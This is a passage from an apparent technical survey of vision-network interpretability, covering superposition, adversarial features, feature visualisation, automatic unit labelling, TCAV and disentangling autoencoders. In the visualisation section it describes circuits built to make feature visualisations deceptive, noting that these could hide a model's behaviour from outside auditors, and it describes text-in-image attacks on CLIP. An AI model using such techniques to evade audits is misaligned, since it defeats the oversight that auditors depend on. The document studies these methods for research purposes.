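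Adding the third direction does not reduce a linear network's minimum error. Without ReLU, the squared errors for the three features presented one at a time add up to 1.5. Shortening the three directions can reduce this total to 1, but no further, and storing two features perpendicularly while dropping the third also gives 1. Elhage and colleagues describe a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the harm from interference, which for a linear network grows with $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the error from negative interference by setting negative outputs to zero.

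Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present independently with probability $p$, and equals 1 when present. The expected squared error for the 120-degree arrangement is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. A network that drops one feature and always outputs its average value has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. The two errors are equal at $p = 1/3$. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the error is about 0.004 with superposition and about 0.048 with one feature dropped. If each is present half the time, superposition has more than twice the error of dropping a feature.

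With five features and two units, a network trained on dense inputs stored the two most important features perpendicularly and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The changes between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension were abrupt. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found a similar split in toy networks with 1,000 features, where the length of each feature's vector was close to either 0 or 1 and the more frequent features were better represented. Changing the strength of the penalty on large weights altered how much superposition occurred.

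Images plausibly meet the sparsity condition, since most positions in most photographs contain no curve, dog head or wheel. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than the plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of the vectors in a "Base" vision transformer, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.04. A slightly negative offset before the ReLU can remove interference that small.

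Three features cannot each have their own unit when there are only two units, however the plane is rotated, so at least one unit must be polysemantic. In the 120-degree arrangement, the first unit has a value of 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, and the second unit has a value of 0.87 for the second feature and −0.87 for the third.

### The linear representation hypothesis

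Superposition suggests looking for concepts in directions, of which there may be many more than there are units. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give this idea a precise form, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation vector $a$ with $d$ coordinates is a weighted sum

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i\, d_i$$

of directions $d_i$ of length 1 from a fixed dictionary, under three conditions:

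- The dictionary has many more directions than the vector has coordinates, $c \gg d$.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular, so that $|d_i \cdot d_j| \le \varepsilon$ for any two of them and some small $\varepsilon$.
- The sum is sparse, with at most $k$ of the weights $z_i$ different from zero and $k \ll c$.

The three conditions depend on each other. If there were only as many directions as coordinates, the directions could be exactly perpendicular and there would be no superposition. Without near-perpendicularity or sparsity, interference would make it hard to tell which features are active. To give an idea of scale, Fel and colleagues use 32,000 directions for the 768 coordinates of a DINOv2 patch vector, with about eight active for each patch. (These are settings they chose, and they find that DINOv2 fits the hypothesis only in part.)

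Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural format for a network built mostly from weighted sums. A unit in the next layer can read a feature stored along a direction in one step, but would need several steps to read one stored in a more complicated way. This explains why a network would use directions, but not why those directions should match concepts that people recognise.

### Does superposition explain real units?

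The toy model shows that superposition can occur and can produce polysemantic units, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results extend to real networks. A polysemantic unit is not sufficient evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can respond to several features even when the features are perpendicular and there are no more features than units, if the features do not line up with the axes. The mixed units for stripes and wheels are an example.

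Cammarata challenges this view most directly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. Cammarata co-authored the InceptionV1 study in which a car feature seemed to spread into units for dogs, but now considers this interpretation a mistake, because no later unit reads the combination that would recover the car. Cammarata also trained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost no units in the original network were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the improved one.

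Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room forced unrelated features to share units, the small networks should have been the hardest to read. They were broadly readable too, but their units covered coarser concepts. For example, a small network had one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate units for specific cars. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a unit comes to respond to more things during training through a series of related steps. For example, one unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The first and last look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know about the middle step.

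Recent work on language models partly supports this view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of MLP unit activations in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most units had one role that mattered much more than any other, although some were polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. However, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep the rise in loss to at most 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many units as the smallest.

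Cammarata's results considerably weaken the case that superposition caused the confusing units in InceptionV1, but they do not rule out superposition elsewhere. How easy a unit is to interpret depends partly on judgement, and a layer full of readable units could still represent other features as combinations of those units. The findings also concern units that follow a nonlinearity. The axes of CLIP's output vectors and DINOv2's patch vectors are not special, so there is still little reason to expect their coordinates to be readable.

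### Patterns that people cannot see

Even a unit that responds to a single feature will be hard to interpret if people cannot perceive that feature. Adversarial examples suggest that such features exist. These are images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in the same study that compared units with random directions. They made AlexNet classify a series of ordinary photographs as ostriches. Many of their altered digit images also misled networks trained separately on different data, so the errors were not specific to one network.

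Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the alterations change real features of the images, ones that help to predict the label but are easy to disturb. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

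$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 ,$$

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if it remains so when an adversary chooses the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor a dog's ears over an invisible pattern that predicts "dog" equally well.

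To test whether such patterns predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the patterns were, as far as possible, the only helpful information. They took an image, for example of a cat, and chose a target class, such as "dog". They altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a dog, and then labelled it "dog". To a person, the result looks like a cat with the wrong label. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

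In one version, the target class was picked at random, so the visible content carried almost no information about the new label. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all the cats might be labeled "dog". A classifier that learned from the visible content of this second set would classify real cats as dogs. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and of a restricted version of ImageNet.

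| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A possible flaw in the random version is that the alterations also add faint traces of the target class's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh, who found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. The fixed version is more convincing because the classifier still scored far above chance even though the visible features point to the wrong class.

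In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues began with a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activation vector in the classifier as the training image. The new images thus contained mainly the features that the classifier used. A new network given standard training on these images had good accuracy on normal test images and also resisted adversarial changes. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Vulnerability to adversarial changes therefore depends on the features in the training data, as well as on the network and the training method.

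Later work accepts much of this evidence but disagrees about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small, highly predictive parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people might be able to understand them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that truly useful features should be enough to learn good representations, not just one classifier, and that non-robust features do not meet this stricter standard.

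Not all adversarial examples depend on such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network could not learn anything that carried over to normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

These disputes don't resolve the main problem for interpretation, which is that a classifier can use information people do not notice in an image. When it does, a description that mentions only ears and tails omits part of what the classifier does. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, and that the problem has to be addressed during training, for example by using adversarial examples. Their experiments used image classifiers trained on labels,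 so they do not show how much CLIP or DINOv2 relies on similar patterns.

### One regularity in many places

The last explanation comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". The representation is fractured if the network uses several separate mechanisms for one regularity, such as the symmetry of faces, where one would do. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background.

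The evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it for every pixel produces the image. Because each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, a researcher can display the unit's entire behaviour as a picture.

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw identical-looking images of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked from sets of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks behind those images to make the next set. Nobody had set out to draw a skull. For the second, they gave an equivalent architecture random weights and trained it to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error.

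The hidden units of the Picbreeder network and its copy differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network might open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while changing one in the copy distorts the image and nearly always breaks its symmetry. Images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

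Kumar and colleagues tested whether mixed coordinates explain the difference, since the copy could have the same tidy organisation along other directions. They displayed each layer along its main directions of variation, and changed all the weights at once along random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways. The disorder also remained in networks that used only ReLU.

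Such differences don't show in the outputs alone, so an accuracy test cannot detect a fractured representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case as two representations that match on everything observed but differ when someone intervenes on them.

It is less clear that gradient descent is to blame. The two networks differ in several other ways: Picbreeder's networks began small and grew, human taste guided the search, and symmetry appeared long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target matters most. They cite an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley, which gave the same kind of evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as targets and got much more bloated networks than the originals.

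A more serious limitation is that each copy learned from one image. Training on a single skull does little to encourage a network to learn symmetry as a general rule, but learning the rule once might be more efficient if the network had to draw thousands of skulls. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to future experiments.

The evidence that large models have fractured representations, with separate mechanisms for the same concept, is indirect. For example, an image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed to do the same for an ape's hand. It may have had separate mechanisms for the two, but it may also have had too few pictures of ape hands to learn from. InceptionV1's dog-head circuit offers a more direct view of a trained vision network. Its two mirror-image pathways look like a fracture, but they feed a single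 later unit.

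## Reading a trained network's features: visualisation, labelling and concept directions

Before researchers could trace InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, they had to know what each of its units responds to. Researchers can find this out by generating an image that strongly activates a unit, or by labelling the unit automatically from the images that activate it. They can also start from a concept, such as "striped", and look for a matching direction in latent space. Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2023 and were designed mainly for the units of convolutional networks. Researchers still use several of them, but on newer kinds of features.

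### Generating an image that activates a unit

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. For a unit with activation $a(x)$ on image $x$, the basic algorithm is:

1. Start with an image $x$ of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x a(x)$, which gives the effect on the activation of a small increase in each pixel value.
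3. Replace $x$ with $x + \eta \nabla_x a(x)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. Return to step 2 until the activation stops rising.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applied such a procedure to single positions, whole channels, entire layers and class scores. The procedure also works for any direction $v$ in latent space, by maximising the dot product of $v$ and the activation vector.

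Without further constraints, an image optimised to activate a unit usually looks like noise. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of AlexNet's 150,528 input values, and each weight has a magnitude of about 0.01. Changing each value by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the sum by about 15. The change is barely visible and need not resemble any object. Adversarial examples rely on the same weakness, and networks trained to resist them produce these noisy patterns less often.

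Researchers therefore restrict the search. Many early methods maximise $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R(x)$ penalises unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes noise but also suppresses real edges. Other methods shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third approach searches only among images that a separate generator can produce. This gives realistic pictures, but it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

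Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the image as a sum of waves and favoured the broad, low-frequency ones. Together with random transformations, this worked well on networks of that period but failed on deeper ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that its images for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Their method, MACO, rules this out. Each wave has a magnitude $r$, which sets its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which sets its position. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

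$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. The choice is based on psychological experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

Fel and colleagues compared the methods by generating images for 500 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer and giving them to six other classifiers. The classifiers assigned the intended class to 48 to 84% of the MACO images and 25 to 62% of the images from the older method. In a test with 174 people, MACO images also helped participants predict what would activate a class unit, while images from the older method were not significantly better than no images.

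A more natural image does not necessarily explain the unit better. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less realistic. They acknowledge that images may need to depart from natural statistics to show a network's reliance on spurious patterns, which MACO prevents. The newer method *VITAL* (2025) produces cleaner class images than MACO, whose patterns are often repetitive, but all the methods compared in the paper have trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

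### When a visualisation is misleading

Even a clear visualisation can have nothing to do with a unit's normal behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved this by building networks that deceive the method. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for photographs and 0 for visualisations, including unfinished ones. With a large constant $k$, their circuit in effect computes

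$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)).$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A = F$, so the new unit responds to feathers. During visualisation, the second term is zero and $A = D$, so gradient ascent produces an image of a doughnut. Adding such a circuit for every unit in InceptionV1's last layer gave each class the visualisation of another class, and reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

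A second technique, which needs no classifier, adds a term to each unit. The term is zero for natural images and becomes active only at the much higher activations that visualisation reaches. In ResNet-50, this made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. Ordinary training is unlikely to create such circuits, but a company could add them to hide a model's behaviour from an outside auditor.

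Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They measured how similarly a class visualisation and photographs of that class activate each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A visualisation that activates the "cat" output therefore does so largely without activating the intermediate features that photographs of cats activate. They tested only class visualisations made with the 2017 method, so the result does not directly discredit MACO or visualisations of hidden units. The circuit that Cammarata and colleagues built by hand also independently supports the account of InceptionV1's curve detectors.

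The theoretical problem is more general. Suppose that visualisation works perfectly and finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. Consider two units that each see only two pixels, with values between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2 .$$

$f$ and $g$ both have their minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$, so their visualisations are identical. But on the image $(1,0)$, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1.

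Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of using the images that most and least activate a unit can guarantee better predictions of its activation on a new image than always guessing halfway between the maximum and minimum. No method can even guarantee telling which of the two the new activation is closer to. These are worst-case results, and a typical trained unit may be much more predictable, but a visualisation alone cannot show that it is. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining them with other methods, such as looking at real images that activate the unit.

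### Labelling units automatically

Looking at real images one unit at a time is slow, since a network can have thousands of units. The *Network Dissection* method of Bau and colleagues was the first to automate the work on a large scale. Its image collection, Broden, has labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 47 textures and 11 colours, as well as scenes and materials. For each unit $k$, the procedure is:

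1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Choose a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region $M_k$ where it exceeds $T_k$.
4. Compare the marked regions with the region $L_c$ that people labelled as concept $c$, using the intersection over union across all relevant images:

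$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

5. Give the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Suppose that a collection has 100,000 pixels and a unit is active on 500 of them.

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 1,000 | 300 | 300 / 1,200 = 0.25 |
| car | 9,000 | 450 | 450 / 9,050 ≈ 0.05 |

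The unit gets the label "wheel", even though more of its active pixels lie on cars than on wheels, because it is inactive over so much of each car.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit and a concept cover equally large areas, the unit passes when about 8% of its active area lies on the concept. But the fixed 0.5% threshold works against common concepts. If a colour covers a fifth of all pixels, a unit active on 0.5% of pixels can score at most about 0.025, even if it responds only to that colour. According to Bau and colleagues, changing the cut-off alters the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks. Labels of individual units call for more caution than these rankings.

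Extending the method's fixed vocabulary is slow, because someone has to outline each new concept in many images. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free text. Their system, MILAN, learned from descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks. For each unit, three people looked at the most strongly activating regions from 15 images and described what they had in common. Given such a set of regions $E$ from a new unit, MILAN looks for the description $d$ that maximises

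$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2 .$$

The first term favours descriptions that people would probably give for these regions, and the second penalises those they would give for almost any unit. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001. Using the first term alone, MILAN would choose "animals". With both terms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.38, so MILAN chooses the more specific description.

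MILAN's descriptions of features in networks it had not been trained on matched human descriptions better than *Network Dissection*'s labels did, scoring 0.31 to 0.38 on a standard measure of text similarity, compared with 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN still made mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. A later system, *DeViL* (2023), scored 0.382 on the same kind of data, compared with 0.362 for MILAN, so progress on this measure was slow.

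Better evidence for MILAN's labels comes from using them to change a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes, writing the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. On test images with a random class name in the corner, its accuracy was 58.8%, against 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN described 300 of 1,024 units as responding to text. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, while a similar procedure that ignored the descriptions gained less than 1. (The choice of 13 made use of the misleading images. Without them the gain was 3.1 points.)

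Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for human descriptions by using CLIP, which connects images with text. Their method starts with any set of images and a list of possible labels, usually the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores how well each word matches each image. The method then records the unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores best fit these activations. Plain cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gave too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. The measure they adopted gives more weight to images that strongly activate the unit and, like MILAN, penalises generic words.

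*CLIP-Dissect* labelled all the units in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng checked its accuracy on output units, whose correct label is the name of their class. In a scene-recognition network, with the same vocabulary for both methods, *CLIP-Dissect* found the exact name for 58% of the output units tested, compared with 44% for *Network Dissection*. Output units are unusually easy to label because training assigns each of them a nameable class. On 500 randomly chosen units, people judged 65.5% of the descriptions a good match. The method depends on what CLIP can recognise, and it sometimes gives a label more abstract than the unit's behaviour justifies.

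### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied versions of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder and found units that respond to a concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, images of the word "spider", Spider-Man in costume and drawings of the character. Others respond to an emotion, a region of the world or a season. The name "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience, where researchers had found human brain cells that respond to photographs and drawings of Halle Berry and to her written name.

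In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable and another 18% to be polysemantic with interpretable parts. For one unit, which responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. When the activation was above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower activations, the unit also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. A label based only on the strongest examples would miss these associates.

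The units also helped to reveal that text in an image can make CLIP misclassify it. Writing "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat made CLIP classify it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. A finance unit responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers used such text to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. They also found troubling associations, including a "Middle East" unit linked to terrorism.

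A catalogue of units leaves out much of what CLIP represents. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of units, rather than a separate unit for each person. OpenAI's research summary *multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP often recognised photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information lies along a direction or in a more complex pattern.

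### Testing a concept direction

If someone already has a concept in mind, they can look for its direction without first finding a unit. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for this called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It asks whether a class score depends on a concept such as stripes:

1. Collect images of the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random images.
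2. Record their activation vectors at some layer and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
3. Take the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, on the concept's side. This is the concept activation vector $v_C$.
4. For each image $x$ of the class $k$ under study, such as zebras, measure how the class score $h_k$ changes when the activation vector $f(x)$ moves slightly in that direction:

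$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C .$$

5. Compute the fraction of the class's images for which this number is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If the gradient for one zebra image is $(2, -1)$ and $v_C = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $S = 0.4$ and the image counts as positive. If 80 of 100 zebra images are positive, the score is 0.8.

Random images used in place of the concept would also produce a vector and a score. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images in the comparison set. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it does not. In one layer of GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

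The TCAV paper also tested the method on networks whose behaviour could be checked. Four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong at different rates. Their accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each relied on the image. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the image, while for cucumbers this varied, and the TCAV scores followed both patterns. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a high score for the mildest grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The network did often mistake the mildest grade for the next one up.

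A high score still does not prove that the direction represents the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, presumably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. The random comparison images do not remove this problem, because a confounding property common in the concept's examples will affect every run.

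The TCAV score also does not measure how much a concept matters, because it counts only the signs of the derivatives. For example, if the class score is a linear function of the layer with weights $(10, 0)$, it depends only on the first unit, and its gradient is the same for every image. A concept vector of about $(0.05, 0.999)$ points almost entirely along the second unit, yet $S = 0.5$ for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. If this slight overlap recurs in each run, the concept also passes the significance test. Because the derivative describes only a very small step, it does not establish what would happen if the concept were clearly present or absent in the image.

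### What researchers use now

Current work still relies on images that activate a feature, but the feature is often a learned direction instead of a unit. Colin and colleagues (2026) compared six vision transformers using features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few entries of a much longer code. Participants saw a MACO image of each feature as well as the natural images and heatmaps.

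Features in early layers may be active in only one or a few patches of an image, so whole images can be a poor guide to them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore shows the individual patches that activate a feature most. For later layers, it adds the class labels of the activating images and the classes that score highest when the network's final classifier is applied directly to the feature.

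## Autoencoders trained to give each factor its own coordinate

Visualisation, labelling and concept directions all interpret a network after training. Other researchers have changed the training itself, hoping to get readable coordinates without having to search for them. Most of this work uses autoencoders and aims for a disentangled representation, in which each factor of variation affects only its own coordinate or block of coordinates. The training images have no labels for the factors. Kim and Mnih (2018) point out in *Disentangling by Factorising* that such labels are expensive and that people may leave out factors they find hard to identify.

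### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

An ordinary autoencoder maps each image to a single code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs two numbers for each coordinate $j$, a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$, and the code is a random draw:

$$z_j = \mu_j(x) + \sigma_j(x)\,\varepsilon_j .$$

Here $\varepsilon_j$ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The decoder $g$ rebuilds the image from $z$. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as the representation.

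The loss has two parts. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, write it in essentially this form:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - g(z)\rVert^2 + \beta \cdot \frac12 \sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, averaged over the noise. The sum in the second part, with its factor of ½, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, $q(z|x)$, is from a standard normal distribution, $p(z)$. A coordinate that doesn't depend on the image can have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which adds nothing to the divergence. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 carries precise information and adds about 3.8. Training therefore uses a coordinate only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it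 adds to the divergence, and often leaves some coordinates as pure noise.

An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues proposed β-VAE, which uses a larger value, such as 4. The code then has to use less information, and the hope is that storing the true factors separately is the most efficient way to do this. Reconstruction gets worse, however, and if $\beta$ is too large, the code no longer holds enough information to recover the factors. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by starting with a tight limit on the code's information and relaxing it during training, so that the encoder could learn one factor at a time.

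### Which part of the penalty separates factors

β-VAE's penalty does several things at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, separated them by averaging the KL term over all training images. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes across the whole data set. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

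The first term is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much information the code carries about which image produced it. The second is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the coordinates are statistically independent. For example, if two coordinates are always equal, with value +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest, their total correlation is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The third term keeps each coordinate's own distribution close to the standard normal.

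Kim and Mnih argue that an extra penalty on the first term is unnecessary and harmful, because it removes information that the decoder needs. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds only

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

β-TCVAE, the method of Chen and colleagues, has an equivalent loss. The two differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which would otherwise require a pass through the entire data set at every step. FactorVAE shuffles each coordinate separately across a batch of images, which preserves each coordinate's distribution but breaks the links between coordinates. A second network learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and its outputs give the estimate. β-TCVAE computes a slightly biased estimate directly from the batch. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*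 (2026) combines the different penalties in one loss, with β-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases.

To compare FactorVAE with β-VAE, Kim and Mnih generated sets of images in which one factor stayed fixed and the others varied. They checked how reliably the coordinate that varied least identified the fixed factor. (An earlier test by Higgins and colleagues could give a perfect score to a model that did not encode orientation.) On dSprites, the best average score was about 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE, at about the same reconstruction error. Both could capture position and scale, but neither captured shape robustly. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, their best average scores were similar and FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error.

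### InfoGAN

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, pursued the same goal with a generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind of image generator behind the smile arithmetic of Radford, Metz and Chintala. In a GAN, a discriminator $D$ learns to tell the generator's images from real ones, and the generator $G$ learns to fool it. Nothing in this contest requires any single input number to have a recognisable effect. InfoGAN therefore splits the input into ordinary noise $z$ and a short code $c$, and rewards the generator for making the code's effect visible. Apart from the choice of symbol for the weight $\lambda$, *Where and What?* (2021) writes the objective as

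$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\; V(G,D) - \lambda\, I(c;\,G(c,z)),$$

where $V$ is the usual GAN objective. The mutual information is hard to compute, so an extra network $Q$ tries to recover $c$ from the generated image. The better it does, the higher a lower bound on the mutual information.

InfoGAN separated writing style from shape in handwritten digits, and found codes for hairstyles and glasses in photographs of faces. It rewards information about the code, whereas β-VAE penalises information in the code, which supports Kim and Mnih's view that the penalty is not what separates factors. However, InfoGAN's results were less dependable. Kim and Mnih tested a more stable variant on dSprites, with one code for each continuous factor and a three-way code for shape. The best model learned only scale and appeared to use the code meant for shape to represent position. They suspect the method is sensitive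 to architecture, which they did not tune extensively.

### Why the coordinates line up with anything

Independence cannot explain why a VAE's coordinates match individual factors. If a code's coordinates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, they stay independent after any rotation, and the decoder can undo the rotation. A rotation can therefore mix several factors into every coordinate while the total correlation stays at zero.

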